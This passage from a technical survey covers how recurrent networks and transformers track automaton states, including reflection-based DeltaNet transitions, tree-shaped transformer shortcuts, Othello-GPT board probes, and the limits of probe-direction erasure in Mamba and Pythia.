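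The sum form of the recurrence shows how this can happen. If the network starts from a non-zero state h_0, its state after t inputs is A_t … A_1 h_0 plus one term for each additive vector. The product tracks the automaton, and the other terms add error to the state. At position 32 there are too few of these terms to change the answer, but at position 512 there are 16 times as many, which can be enough to change it.

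All 49 networks that had learned the training length still gave correct answers at position 32 with the additive term set to zero. This contradicted a prediction that Howe had recorded in his own repository before the main runs. He had expected the networks to rely on the term for their correct answers on short sequences, so that zeroing it would ruin their accuracy even at that position.

The repair was less reliable when a network had more reflections than it needed. For parity networks with two or four reflections, it worked for only one or two of the five seeds. Howe suggests that the extra reflections adapt to the additive term during training.

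Training can also move a network away from an exact solution. Howe set the reflections by hand to track S5 perfectly, started the additive term at zero, and then trained the network as usual. The additive term grew, and accuracy at position 512 fell from 1.00 to 0.23. Zeroing the term restored accuracy to 1.00, and networks without the term stayed at 1.00 throughout.

Howe tentatively suggests that training rewards confident answers, which require larger output scores, and that reflections can't lengthen the state but the additive term can. This explanation is incomplete because a linear readout can also raise the scores by increasing its own weights.

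The additive term isn't harmful in every network. Siems and colleagues' four-factor DeltaProduct networks have one and still tracked S5 beyond their training length. But Siems and colleagues trained them on two million sequences of length 128, far more data than Howe's 4,000 sequences of length 32. Howe limits the claim to networks built from reflections, on tasks where the input only has to select a transition. Deleting the additive term would not be a general remedy, because in a language model it also carries the content of the text.

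### Why the two papers count different numbers of reflections

Howe's S4 networks needed three reflections per input and could not learn even the training length with two. Siems and colleagues' networks needed only two, but their task required different outputs.

A reflection changes a vector only along its key, so a product of n reflections leaves every vector perpendicular to all n keys unchanged. Suppose the state has one entry per position, with a 1 where the chosen object is. The symbol that cycles all five objects leaves a vector unchanged only if its five entries are equal. These vectors span one dimension, so the symbol must change the other four, which takes at least four reflections. In general, a cycle of k objects needs k − 1 reflections. Howe's results fit this rule closely. With three reflections on S5, the networks reached only 0.27 accuracy at position 32.

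Representing S4 by cube rotations would need one fewer reflection, but it doesn't work with Howe's readout. The network has to identify which of four positions one object is in, and each position is the correct answer for six of the 24 rotations. Three of those six point the object's diagonal one way and three the opposite way, so for every position the six state vectors average to zero, whatever the starting vector. A linear readout cannot separate groups of states that have the same average. In Siems and colleagues' task, the network has to identify the whole ordering, so each rotation has its own answer and the problem doesn't arise.

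The number of reflections can't be reduced in this way for S5. Howe checked that the five-object cycle needs four reflections in every representation that keeps all the elements of S5 distinct, and both papers found that four were enough. For S4, the number needed depends on the readout as well as the group.

### Staying accurate without correcting errors

Howe's networks without the additive term are still linear recurrences, so by the theorem in the previous section they cannot correct errors in the tracked state. They can stay accurate because their transitions preserve distances. A reflection preserves the distance between any two points even if training has set its mirror at a slightly wrong angle, so the states don't move closer together and old errors don't grow. A transition that shrank every distance by 1% per step would leave 0.6% of the original separation after 512 steps, and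 one that expanded every distance by 1% per step would multiply an error by about 160.

Inaccurate reflections can still introduce new errors, which probably explain the failure on counting modulo 3. The network has to learn a rotation of exactly 120°, and a slightly wrong angle makes it drift like the five-position counter in the previous section. With four reflections per input and no additive term, the median accuracy at position 512 was 0.00, far below chance. This fits systematic drift, because every answer can be off by one if every sequence turns by about the same extra angle. Some seeds still reached 1.00.

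It is not clear why the S5 networks, which also have to learn precise angles, don't drift in the same way. The A5 networks stay accurate too, even though A5 contains no swaps, and this counts against Howe's earlier idea that a swap among the inputs keeps a network exact.

One possible explanation is that the rotations used to count modulo 3 all commute, so a constant error always turns the state in the same direction and adds up. In S4, A5 and S5, later inputs keep changing the direction of earlier errors, so most of the errors cancel on varied sequences. If this explanation is right, an S5 network should drift when its input only repeats the five-object cycle.

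### When training does not find the automaton

In Howe's experiments, the trained networks usually learned the automaton, even when the additive term hid it. Other networks fail to learn it although suitable weights exist, which Shakerinava and colleagues call a learnability gap. They trained AUSSM, the diagonal network whose complex entries have size 1, on sequences of up to 60 symbols. With two layers, it can represent both S3 and A4, but no trained version reached 90% accuracy on either group at length 100 or beyond. A one-layer classical recurrent network reached that accuracy at length 1,000 on both.

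DeltaNet shows the same gap between what it can represent and what it learns. Two layers with the extended range can represent S3, but Siems and colleagues found that they performed poorly and that three were needed in practice. Even five layers were not enough to learn S4.

To test whether training could keep a correct solution, Shakerinava and colleagues started AUSSM near the exact weights for S3. Training then succeeded, and the network worked on sequences at least four times longer than those it had trained on. Good solutions therefore seem to be stable under training in AUSSM, but training from ordinary random weights doesn't reach them. Training with the additive term, by contrast, moved Howe's networks away from an exact solution.

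The additive term does not explain AUSSM's failure, because a simplified AUSSM that Shakerinava and colleagues trained without that term or the step size also failed on S3 and A4. On commutative groups, one layer of the simplified version tracked a product of two counters, modulo 3 and modulo 6, to length 500, compared with 200 for the original, but it tracked parity only to length 160, compared with 1,000.

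Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose another explanation, the unexplored-states hypothesis, in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*. As Howe summarizes it, networks fail on long inputs because they reach states that training has not covered. Howe argues that this cannot explain why training spoils an exact solution, since the network starts with the correct set of reachable states.

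That argument seems right about the start of training. An exact S5 tracker has only a few states that matter for the answer, and sequences of 32 symbols are long enough to visit them all. But once the additive term has grown, long inputs can push the network into states that short inputs never reach. So unexplored states could still contribute to the spoiled network's failure, even if they didn't cause the additive term to grow.

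### Tracking variables in code

The experiments so far trained the network on the correct state after every input. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and ordinary text rarely includes the state. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) tests this setting with records of interactive Python sessions. Commands reorder the values of five variables, and an occasional print statement shows part of the result. To predict the printed value, the model has to track every reordering since the values were last known.

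Three models were trained, each with 280 million parameters: a transformer, a standard DeltaNet and a DeltaNet with the extended range. The 15,000 training records contained up to 64 commands, with up to eight commands between prints. Only the extended DeltaNet learned to track the variables reliably, and it kept doing so on longer records with less frequent prints. Each command could be any reordering in S5, but it spans several tokens, so DeltaNet has several updates to carry it out.

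Siems and colleagues then examined this model's transitions. Only one head in the network, head 3 of layer 12, consistently set β to about 2, and its keys occupied far fewer dimensions than those of any other head. To test whether the model used this head, they gradually scaled β down in one head of layer 12 at a time, until β could no longer exceed 1. Accuracy fell sharply when they scaled it down in head 3 and stayed the same when they did so in the others.

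This is stronger evidence than the β values alone, because it shows that changing the transitions changes the model's answers. But reducing β from 2 to 1 turns a reflection into an erasure, so it would damage whatever the head stored, even if that wasn't the order of the variables. A more precise test of the automaton would compare the head's combined transition over each command with the reordering in that command.

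A separate experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer. After further training on Python records of 64 commands, it could track simple swaps with frequent prints, but its accuracy fell quickly as prints became rarer. It did not learn to track arbitrary reorderings.

### Reflections in ordinary language modelling

Reflections seem to matter less for ordinary text. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) compared versions of a language model that differed in whether their transitions could reflect. DeltaNet uses one number, β, to control both how much it erases and how much it writes. Gated DeltaNet-2 replaces β with separate sets of gates for erasing and writing. Apart from a forgetting factor, its transition is I − k(b ⊙ k)ᵀ, where b contains the erase gates, one for each entry of the key k, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

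If every entry of b is 2, this matrix is an ordinary reflection. Unequal entries allow other updates. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and b = (2, 0), for example, the matrix is

| 0 | 0 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |

This transition sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1), so it merges two automaton states in a single step, as a write does in a flip-flop. It can also lengthen a vector, which DeltaNet's transitions never do. For example, it sends (1, 1) to (0, 2).

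Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with erase gates limited either to the range from 0 to 1 or to the range from 0 to 2. The wider range barely changed average accuracy on a set of language and common-sense tests (53.04%, compared with 53.11% for the narrower range), and retrieval results were just as close. Either training on web text does little to encourage reflections, or these tests rarely require them. We can't tell which from these scores, but measuring how often the trained erase gates exceed 1 would help.

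### When the model cannot see every swap

A model reading real code also often can't tell what a command did. For example, a program might swap two variables only if a random number is below one half. The model then has to keep a probability for each possible order, and the output of a later print statement rules some orders out. In their paper on code, Siems and colleagues analysed this case mathematically and gave worked examples, but they didn't train models on it.

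After a print, the correct calculation sets the probabilities of impossible cases to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. That division is nonlinear because the sum depends on the current state. A linear recurrence can do the division in its readout instead, but then the numbers in its state may keep shrinking.

A system with three possible states starts with the probabilities (0, ½, ½). An uncertain command moves half of the probability in states 2 and 3 to state 1, which gives (½, ¼, ¼). A print then rules out state 1. The correct probabilities are (0, ½, ½) again, but the linear recurrence holds (0, ¼, ¼). Each repetition of the command and print halves these numbers. In standard 16-bit floating point, they round to zero after about two dozen repetitions, and the readout can no longer recover the probabilities. Doubling the numbers at every print would fix this sequence,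 but a second print right after the first would then double numbers that had not been halved.

The additive term can't solve the problem when the network stores a probability for every complete order, because the term depends only on the input. A print that shows one variable leaves many orders possible, and their correct probabilities depend on the current state.

A more compact representation stores, for each position, the probability that it holds each value. The additive term is useful here because it lets a print write a 1 directly into the entry it confirms. This works as long as prints regularly cover all the variables. But suppose a program repeatedly makes an uncertain swap of positions 2 and 3, and then prints that position 2 has its original value. The print restores the entry for position 2 each time. The entry for position 3, which the print confirms only indirectly, falls from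 1 to ½, then ¼, and so on.

The analysis covers only two natural representations, so it doesn't prove that every linear recurrence must fail. With finite precision, the possible probabilities form a finite set, so in principle a linear recurrence could treat each combination as a separate automaton state. Siems and colleagues estimate that this would take 10^81 states for ten values with ten levels of probability per entry. If the input specifies exactly what every command does, the compact representation contains only 0s and 1s, no division is needed, and the reflections that the extended DeltaNet learned are enough.

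## How transformers represent a state they do not carry forward

A linear recurrent network can store a tracked state and carry it from one input to the next, although errors can build up in it. Transformers have no equivalent storage, because a layer's attention can retrieve from earlier positions only what the layers below computed there. Researchers have nevertheless decoded tracked states from transformers with near-perfect accuracy, so a successful probe does not show that a network updates its state from one input to the next.

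### Combining updates in a tree

A transformer could imitate a recurrent network by using one layer per update, but an input of 1,000 symbols would then need 1,000 layers. Liu, Ash and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that, for any finite automaton, a transformer can give the correct state at every position of an input of length T with a number of layers proportional to log T. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the input. They also limit the width of the layers, because a wide enough network could memorize the answer to every input.

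The network combines the updates of neighbouring symbols in pairs, then pairs of pairs, before applying them to any state, as in the NC1 circuits that simulate automata. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* describes such updates as a monoid, a set with a rule for combining elements and an element that changes nothing. The rule has to be associative, meaning the grouping doesn't affect the result, so combining the updates in a tree gives the same answer as calculating step by step.

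The light switch starts at "off" and follows the parity string 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0, where 1 means "flip" and 0 means "keep". Step by step, the light goes on, on, off, on, on, off, on, on, and each state depends on the one before. A tree combines the flips and keeps in pairs, and needs three rounds.

| Round | Combined effect of each block |
|---|---|
| 1 | symbols 1–2 flip, 3–4 keep, 5–6 flip, 7–8 flip |
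| 2 | symbols 1–4 flip, 5–8 keep |
| 3 | symbols 1–8 flip |

The whole string flips the light, so it ends on. Blocks that start at the first symbol also give the states after symbols 1, 2 and 4, but the tree never computes the states after symbols 3, 5, 6 and 7. The "keep" for symbols 5–8 means only that the light is the same after symbol 8 as it was after symbol 4, whether on or off.

A transformer that has to give the state at every position can compute the states with overlapping trees. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* describes a version in which each position holds the combined effect of the most recent symbols, and each layer doubles the number of symbols included.

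| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 1 (last 2 symbols) | flip | flip | flip | keep | flip | flip | keep | flip |
| Layer 2 (last 4) | flip | flip | keep | flip | keep | flip | flip | keep |
| Layer 3 (last 8) | flip | flip | keep | flip | flip | keep | flip | flip |
| True state | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on |

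By layer 3, every position holds the correct state, with "flip" standing for "on". But position 8 gets its state by combining its own result for symbols 5–8 with position 4's result for symbols 1–4. It can't use the state after symbol 7, because position 7 doesn't compute that state until the same layer.

Linear recurrent networks use the same pairwise method during training, as a faster way to compute a recurrence that can also run one step at a time. The transformer has no such step-by-step form.

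### Shortcuts that trained transformers find

Some automata have even shallower shortcuts. One layer is enough for parity. Attention adds up the 1s, and the feed-forward layer looks up whether the total is odd. Or consider a walker in a corridor who moves left or right at each step and stays put when a wall is in the way. The walker's position depends only on the last wall they reached and the net number of steps since. Liu and colleagues show that two layers can compute this position for a corridor of any length.

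Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including those for A5 and S5, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. In a network trained on the corridor task, some attention heads summed all earlier moves and others picked out the latest contact with a wall, as in the theoretical construction. Liu and colleagues don't claim that trained networks match their constructions in general.

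These solutions are fragile. The parity networks were trained on strings in which half the symbols were 1s, and they lost accuracy as that proportion changed. They did worst on counts of 1s that were rare in training, as one would expect if they count first and then look up the answer. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings. Unfamiliar position numbers were part of the cause, since randomly shifting the positions during training helped but didn't fix the problem. An LSTM, a classical gated recurrent network, kept 100% accuracy in all these tests.

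A network that counts therefore depends on a quantity that isn't part of the automaton. Parity has two states, but the count can take 101 values on strings of 100 symbols, and training has to cover them.

### Telling the algorithms apart

High accuracy alone can't show whether a transformer uses a tree, a count or something else. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* describes the patterns that several algorithms would produce inside a model, then searches for them. Most of its experiments use Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, trained further on sequences of 100 reorderings of three or five objects. The model has to give the current order after each reordering.

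Their main test was prefix patching. They ran the model on two sequences that differed only in the first reordering. During the second run, they replaced one layer's activations at every position up to some position t with those from the first run. If the model then gave the first run's answer, the replaced activations still contained information that the final position needed.

The length of the stretch that must be replaced distinguishes the algorithms. On eight symbols, a step-by-step algorithm passes the effect of the first symbol along one position per layer, so the stretch would have to reach position 1 before the first layer, position 2 after it, then 3, then 4. In a tree, the distance doubles with each layer, so the stretch would have to reach positions 1, 2, 4 and 8. If a constant number of layers processes the whole sequence at once, replacing the first position is enough up to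 a certain layer, and after that the whole sequence must be replaced.

Linear probes gave a second test. In a tree, the number of symbols covered doubles with each layer, so the share of positions where a probe can find the current order should double too. In a step-by-step algorithm, that share should grow by the same amount with each layer.

The trained models fell into two groups, and the two tests always agreed on each model's group. Models in the first group showed the pattern of a tree. Models in the second group first computed parity, meaning whether the current order was an odd or even number of swaps from the start, and used a tree for the rest. In a model from the second group that tracked three objects, a probe after about two layers gave the correct order a probability of one third. Parity alone allows no better, since three of the six possible orders share each parity.

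Patching confirmed the split, showing that the final position already held the parity of the second sequence after the early layers. Restoring earlier positions then gave answers that were partly right but had the wrong parity. These models also had attention heads that attended mainly to odd reorderings. In three-object models, the clearest one did so at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the clearest head in a pure tree model.

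In the parity-first models for three objects, the six orders formed a triangular prism in the residual stream. One direction gave the parity, and the other two separated three pairs of orders. The two-layer linear recurrence for S3 also splits the state into a parity and one of three values. But the recurrence stores each part and updates it with each input, while the transformer computes the parity from the whole sequence and uses a tree to compute the rest of the state.

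The experiments give little reason to think that transformers avoid step-by-step tracking when they could do it. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, so it could not make 100 separate updates in one pass, while a tree needs only seven rounds. It is more surprising that the three-object models didn't compute the whole order in a constant number of layers, since that is possible for S3.

The researchers also caution that the patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence for the algorithms. In the tree models, for instance, the strongest attention links had redundant and crossing branches, perhaps because several trees overlap.

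Which algorithm a model learned depended partly on chance, since changing only the order of the training data could change it. Models that were first trained to predict parity consistently learned the parity-first method, even when they would otherwise have learned the pure tree. Both kinds of model were accurate up to roughly their training length and then failed abruptly, but the pure tree models usually stayed accurate on longer sequences. The parity-first models continued to get the parity right for some time after they began getting the full order wrong.

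### The board inside Othello-GPT

Reordering tasks require the model to output the state, but a model that only predicts the next symbol might not need to represent one. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves does not directly show the current board.

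Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games written as lists of squares. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. The model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorization, they trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was 0.02%.

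They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes always misclassified at least 20% of squares, but a small nonlinear network misclassified as few as 1.7%. On an untrained transformer, the nonlinear probe misclassified 26%, so the probe couldn't have computed the board by itself from traces of the moves.

The linear probes failed because of the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white labels. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "theirs" on white's, so colour is an exclusive-or of ownership and turn, which a linear probe cannot separate even when it has both.

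The mine/theirs coding would be awkward for a state carried from move to move. A disc that a move flips keeps its label, because its colour and the player to move both change, while every other disc already on the board switches label. A recurrent network would have to relabel all those other discs at every turn. A transformer that works out the board separately at each position does not have to relabel anything.

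Even 75% needs a comparison, since much of the board is easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a decoder could predict the squares without Othello-GPT. The decoder was given whether a disc had been placed on each square, by which player and how long ago, but it did not compute flips. It reached 80% accuracy on black, white and empty, which Garg treats as a floor that a probe has to beat. The linear black/white probe scored 74%, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks flips. For mine/theirs, the floor was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%. This is strong evidence that the representation includes the flips, since ignoring them is the only reason the decoder falls short of a perfect score.

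Nanda and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board it represents by adding the probe's directions to the residual stream, which changed the owner of one disc in that representation. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change. Its output therefore depends on the board it represents, which is the third criterion for a state-machine explanation.

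From about the middle of the game, however, the model sometimes worked out the legal moves at an earlier layer than it did the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Changing a disc still altered the predictions in these positions, so the model seems to use the board along with other methods.

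It is also unclear how Othello-GPT computes the board. A linear probe can find which discs the latest move flipped, which is what a recurrent network would need to update the previous board. But as Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer would need about 60 layers to update the board move by move through a whole game, and Othello-GPT has eight. Combining complete updates in a tree doesn't look feasible either. Any series of reorderings of five objects is equivalent to one of 120 reorderings, but the combined effect of ten Othello moves depends on the starting board, and there are too many possible boards to list.

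The representation does not seem limited to one small model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that a linear mapping could closely align their internal representations. This similarity does not explain how any of the models computes the board from the moves.

### When the written text carries the state

A transformer can carry a state forward by writing it down. With chain of thought, a model writes intermediate steps before its final answer, and each step becomes part of its next input. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, studied GPT-2 models that read a list of group elements and then wrote the running product after each one. They used Z60, A4 × Z5 and A5, the same three 60-element groups as Merrill and colleagues. One layer was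 enough to learn all three at every length tried, up to 100, which a one-layer transformer without written steps could not do.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the update inside a larger model trained on A5. By swapping activations between runs, they found that the feed-forward layers, especially the last few, computed most of the update. Of the 3,600 combinations of previous state and new input, exactly 60 lead to each next state. In the last feed-forward layer, 90% of the neurons each responded mainly to combinations that lead to a single next state, and 15.5% responded to exactly the 60 combinations for that state.

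Zhang and colleagues also compared the sets of active neurons between prompts. The sets should be identical if two prompts lead to the same state, and share no neurons if they lead to different states. On a scale where 1 means that both hold perfectly, the model averaged 0.991. They conclude that the model contains an implicit automaton. However, the state is also the next word the model has to write, so any accurate model needs some activity near its output that sorts prompts by state.

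Changing the written text is a better test of the update. When Zhang and colleagues replaced earlier written states with false ones but left the latest one intact, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. When they replaced the latest one, accuracy fell to 1.7%. An automaton would behave the same way, because it needs only the current state and the next input. In a group, the same input never takes two different states to the same state, so an automaton that continues from a false state must give a wrong answer. The evidence would be stronger if a check showed that the model's wrong answers are the ones that follow from the false state.

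The state machine here consists of the transformer and its text together. The map from the text to the automaton's state is as simple as possible, since it only reads the last written state. The model has to choose one of 60 symbols when it writes a state, which removes any errors in its activations that are too small to change the choice. A linear recurrence has no step between states that removes errors in this way.

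The written text isn't always the only place a transformer stores the state. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on examples containing false written states, which raised its accuracy when the latest written state was false from 1.7% to 89.6%. They suggest that the model learned to retrieve the correct state from the position where it had computed it, before the false one appeared in the text.

Written steps also don't guarantee that a model works on longer inputs. After training on up to 20 elements, a model without position numbers was right on 98% of sequences of 21, but 53% of sequences of 23 and none of 30. An LSTM was right on all of them. The update is the same at every step, so the problem may lie in finding the input that belongs to the next step. Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on parity with written steps and attention that favoured recent positions, and it remained perfectly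 accurate on longer strings.

### A decodable state is not necessarily an updated one

A probe could use the same simple map to read the correct state at all eight positions in the layer-3 row of the parity example. This would seem to meet the first criterion for a state-machine explanation, at least up to that length. But changing the state at position 7 in that row would not change the answer at position 8, because nothing passes from one to the other. In any transformer, what a position computes in the last layer can affect later positions only if the model outputs it as text.

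A change in a lower layer can affect later positions, but not in the way it would in a state machine. Suppose a researcher changes the value at position 4 after layer 2 from "flip" to "keep". The answer at position 8 depends on that value, so it changes. The answers at positions 5, 6 and 7 depend on the values from positions 1, 2 and 3, so they stay the same. In a recurrent parity network, changing the state after symbol 4 would reverse all four later answers.

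In the Othello interventions, Li and colleagues changed the represented board at the latest position and looked at the model's prediction there. This shows that the prediction depends on the represented board, but not that the board at the next move would develop from the altered one. To test for an update, a researcher has to change the state at one position, leave the later inputs alone and check whether all the later states change as the automaton's would. In both transformers and linear recurrent networks, a change to the residual stream after the last layer never reaches the next position, so in a linear recurrent network the researcher has to change the recurrent states.

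## Probing and erasure experiments on Mamba and transformers given the same task

The probing results in the previous section all come from transformers. To find out whether a network with a recurrent state is easier to read than a transformer, researchers have to train both kinds of network on the same task and probe them in the same way. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) does this and finds that neither kind is easier to read on every task. It also shows that researchers can't establish whether a network uses the information by deleting the direction a probe has found, which is a common follow-up test.

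### Five architectures on three tasks

Jiang trained four-layer versions of a transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2 and two classical gated recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. The transformer and the two Mamba models had about 830,000 parameters each. The three tasks were parity, S3 with a swap and a rotation as the two input symbols, and bracket depth, which is the number of brackets currently open in a string with two types of bracket. Depth never exceeded ten. It goes up or down by one at each symbol, so it is a running state, as parity is.

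The networks were trained on 50,000 sequences of 40 symbols, with the correct answer given at every position. Jiang then trained a linear probe on the residual stream after each layer. The table gives average probe accuracy over four training seeds for layers 1 to 4, rescaled so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Network | Parity | S3 | Bracket depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.11, 0.21, 0.45, 1.00 | 0.17, 0.30, 0.56, 1.00 | 0.81, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
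| Mamba-2 | 0.11, 0.23, 0.43, 1.00 | 0.18, 0.28, 0.44, 0.95 | 0.83, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Transformer | 0.11, 0.39, 0.66, 1.00 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.46, 0.91 | 0.99, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| LSTM | 0.10, 0.14, 0.20, 1.00 | 0.14, 0.19, 0.26, 1.00 | 0.73, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| GRU | 0.43, 0.52, 0.82, 1.00 | 0.24, 0.31, 0.84, 1.00 | 0.94, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |

Jiang reports that on parity and S3, Mamba's state becomes readable only at the last layer, while the transformer's becomes readable gradually across layers. On bracket depth, the transformer's state is readable from the first layer, and Mamba's becomes readable at a later layer.

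The numbers support a weaker contrast. On S3, the transformer's profile is almost the same as Mamba-2's, and Mamba's is slightly ahead of both in the middle layers. On parity, the transformer averages 0.66 at the third layer, but its four seeds range from 0.27 to 0.95, so the state also became readable late in some transformers. The difference on bracket depth is more consistent but confined to the first layer.

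Bracket depth is easy to read from early layers because it equals the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so a linear probe can read it from any layer that has counted both. A count also determines parity, but no linear probe can compute parity from the count. In the transformer's first layer, all four attention heads attend almost evenly to the preceding symbols, with slightly more weight on recent ones, and the feed-forward layer then extracts the depth.

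### Larger models and other targets

Jiang repeated the comparison with pretrained language models, fine-tuning Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers, and Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12. On the parity task, probes could fully read the state only in the last two layers of Mamba and the last three of Pythia. On bracket counting in real Python functions, probe accuracy came within one percentage point of its best after 55% of the layers in Pythia and 83% in Mamba.

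The Python scores need a baseline like the one Garg calculated for Othello. Most tokens in the sample are at shallow depths, so probes already scored 86% on Pythia and 82% on Mamba at the input layer. The layer where accuracy rises is therefore more informative than the final accuracy.

Pythia and Mamba models with 1.4 billion parameters showed a similar order on artificial brackets without fine-tuning. Bracket depth was most readable an eighth of the way through Pythia and about halfway through Mamba. But accuracy on parity and S3 stayed close to chance in both models, so this experiment couldn't test whether the order reverses on those tasks.

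Probe results also depend on what the network was trained to output. Jiang trained some four-layer networks to output the depth and others to output the type of the innermost open bracket, using the same input strings. Jiang then probed both groups for the bracket type, on test cases where neither the symbol counts nor the last four symbols revealed it. At the third layer, probe accuracy for networks trained on the type was 96% in transformers and 80% in Mambas. For networks trained on the depth, it was 54% in transformers and 50% in Mambas, where guessing gives 50%.

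This difference between training targets disappeared at 1.4 billion parameters. When Jiang compared Pythia and Mamba at the same task accuracy, the probes scored between 84% and 87% on both. An earlier comparison had seemed to show a difference between architectures, with Pythia near chance and Mamba at 81%, but the two models had reached different accuracies on their task.

Jiang also tried to turn the reversal into a rule that predicts the profile of a new task, but dropped it after testing it on three tasks. Jiang wrote down the predictions before training any networks on these tasks, and none held for both architectures. Two were fairly close, but one was wrong for the transformer and the other for Mamba. The third, on carrying digits in base-4 addition, was far off because the current column of digits is often enough to determine the answer.

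### Readable at length 40, lost by length 120

The probes recovered the state almost perfectly at the training length, but most of the networks did not track it accurately on longer strings. At length 120, the LSTM still scored 100% on both parity and S3, while Mamba scored 77% on parity and 48% on S3, and the transformer scored 67% and 42%.

If these scores average over all 120 positions, a network that was perfect for the first 40 symbols and guessed the rest would score 67% on parity and 44% on S3. The transformer did about this well, and Mamba only somewhat better. Mamba's result is unsurprising because its positive diagonal transitions can't implement either task at every length. Both networks therefore had learned a shortcut, and a linear probe could read the automaton's state from it.

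No network generalized fully on bracket depth. On long strings, the LSTM scored 62% and Mamba 52%. The transformer, which had the most readable first layer, scored lowest at 37%.

Part of Mamba's tracking also bypasses its recurrent state. Each Mamba layer has a short convolution that combines the current position with the three before it. When Jiang trained versions without this convolution, accuracy fell by 12.6 percentage points on S3 and 6.8 on parity. Accuracy on bracket depth rose by 4.0 points, which is small enough to be chance.

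### Why deleting one direction proves little

Since a network may not use what a probe reads, researchers often follow a probe with an intervention. They take the direction w that the probe uses, scaled to length one, and replace each activation h with

h′ = h − (h · w)w,

which removes the part of h along w. If the network's accuracy drops, they conclude that it used the information, and if accuracy stays the same, that it did not. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) extends this to several directions at once, removing subspaces of up to 64 dimensions that align with its probes.

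Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the information, and Jiang gives a two-number example in which it doesn't. Suppose the residual stream stores a bit y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second copy. If the rest of the network reads the first copy, its accuracy collapses although the information is still there. Accuracy stays the same if the network reads the second copy, even though it depends completely on y.

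A new probe, trained on the activations after the deletion, can test whether the information survived. Jiang found that it had in nearly every case. In the transformer's first layer on bracket depth, deleting the direction reduced the network's accuracy by almost a third, but the new probe still had perfect accuracy. In Mamba's last layer on parity, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original's.

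A probe that distinguishes K classes uses up to K − 1 independent directions, and deleting all of them did not remove the information either.

Deleting a probe's direction can also have little effect because of how researchers scale the data. They usually divide each entry of the activations by its standard deviation before training a probe. An entry that barely varies can then get a large weight, and the probe's direction in the original activations may point mostly along that entry, so deleting it hardly changes the activations. This happened in Mamba-130M on parity, where activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting the direction reduced accuracy by 0.02%, but this result doesn't show whether the model needs parity.

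An earlier version of the paper interpreted such results differently. It reported drops below 0.2% at Mamba-130M's final layers and concluded that the most readable layer is not necessarily the one the computation depends on. The current version still finds that the two layers differ on bracket depth, but it now treats the drops as a measure of how fragile a model is to losing one direction, not as a test of whether the model needs the information.

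### Reading and changing the same vector

The standard implementations of Mamba and transformers return different vectors under similar names, which makes the two harder to compare. A Mamba layer returns its own output and the residual stream from before that output was added. A researcher who saves only the second vector is probing one layer too early. The resulting error was 31% of the size of the true vector in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end.

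Pythia's implementation can cause a different error. The last vector in its list of hidden states has passed through the model's final normalization, while an intervention on the last layer changes the vector before normalization. The probe therefore reads a different quantity from the one the intervention changes, and the code gives no warning.

Jiang used the residual stream immediately after each layer, before any final normalization, for every probe and intervention. The earlier version had found no layer of Mamba-130M where deleting a single direction did much damage. With matching vectors, deleting one direction on the bracket task reduced accuracy by 46% at layer 20 of 24, more than the largest drop in Pythia-160M (30%, at layer 8 of 12). Four layers later, the drop in Mamba was 0.7%, although the probe was most accurate there.

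### Erasing everything a linear probe can find

For a stronger test, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, which trains a probe, removes its directions, and repeats both steps on what remains until no linear probe beats chance or a preset limit is reached. Jiang then removed all these directions at once in the running network and measured how much task accuracy fell. Elazar and colleagues had combined erasure with such a measurement in 2021 and called it amnesic probing.

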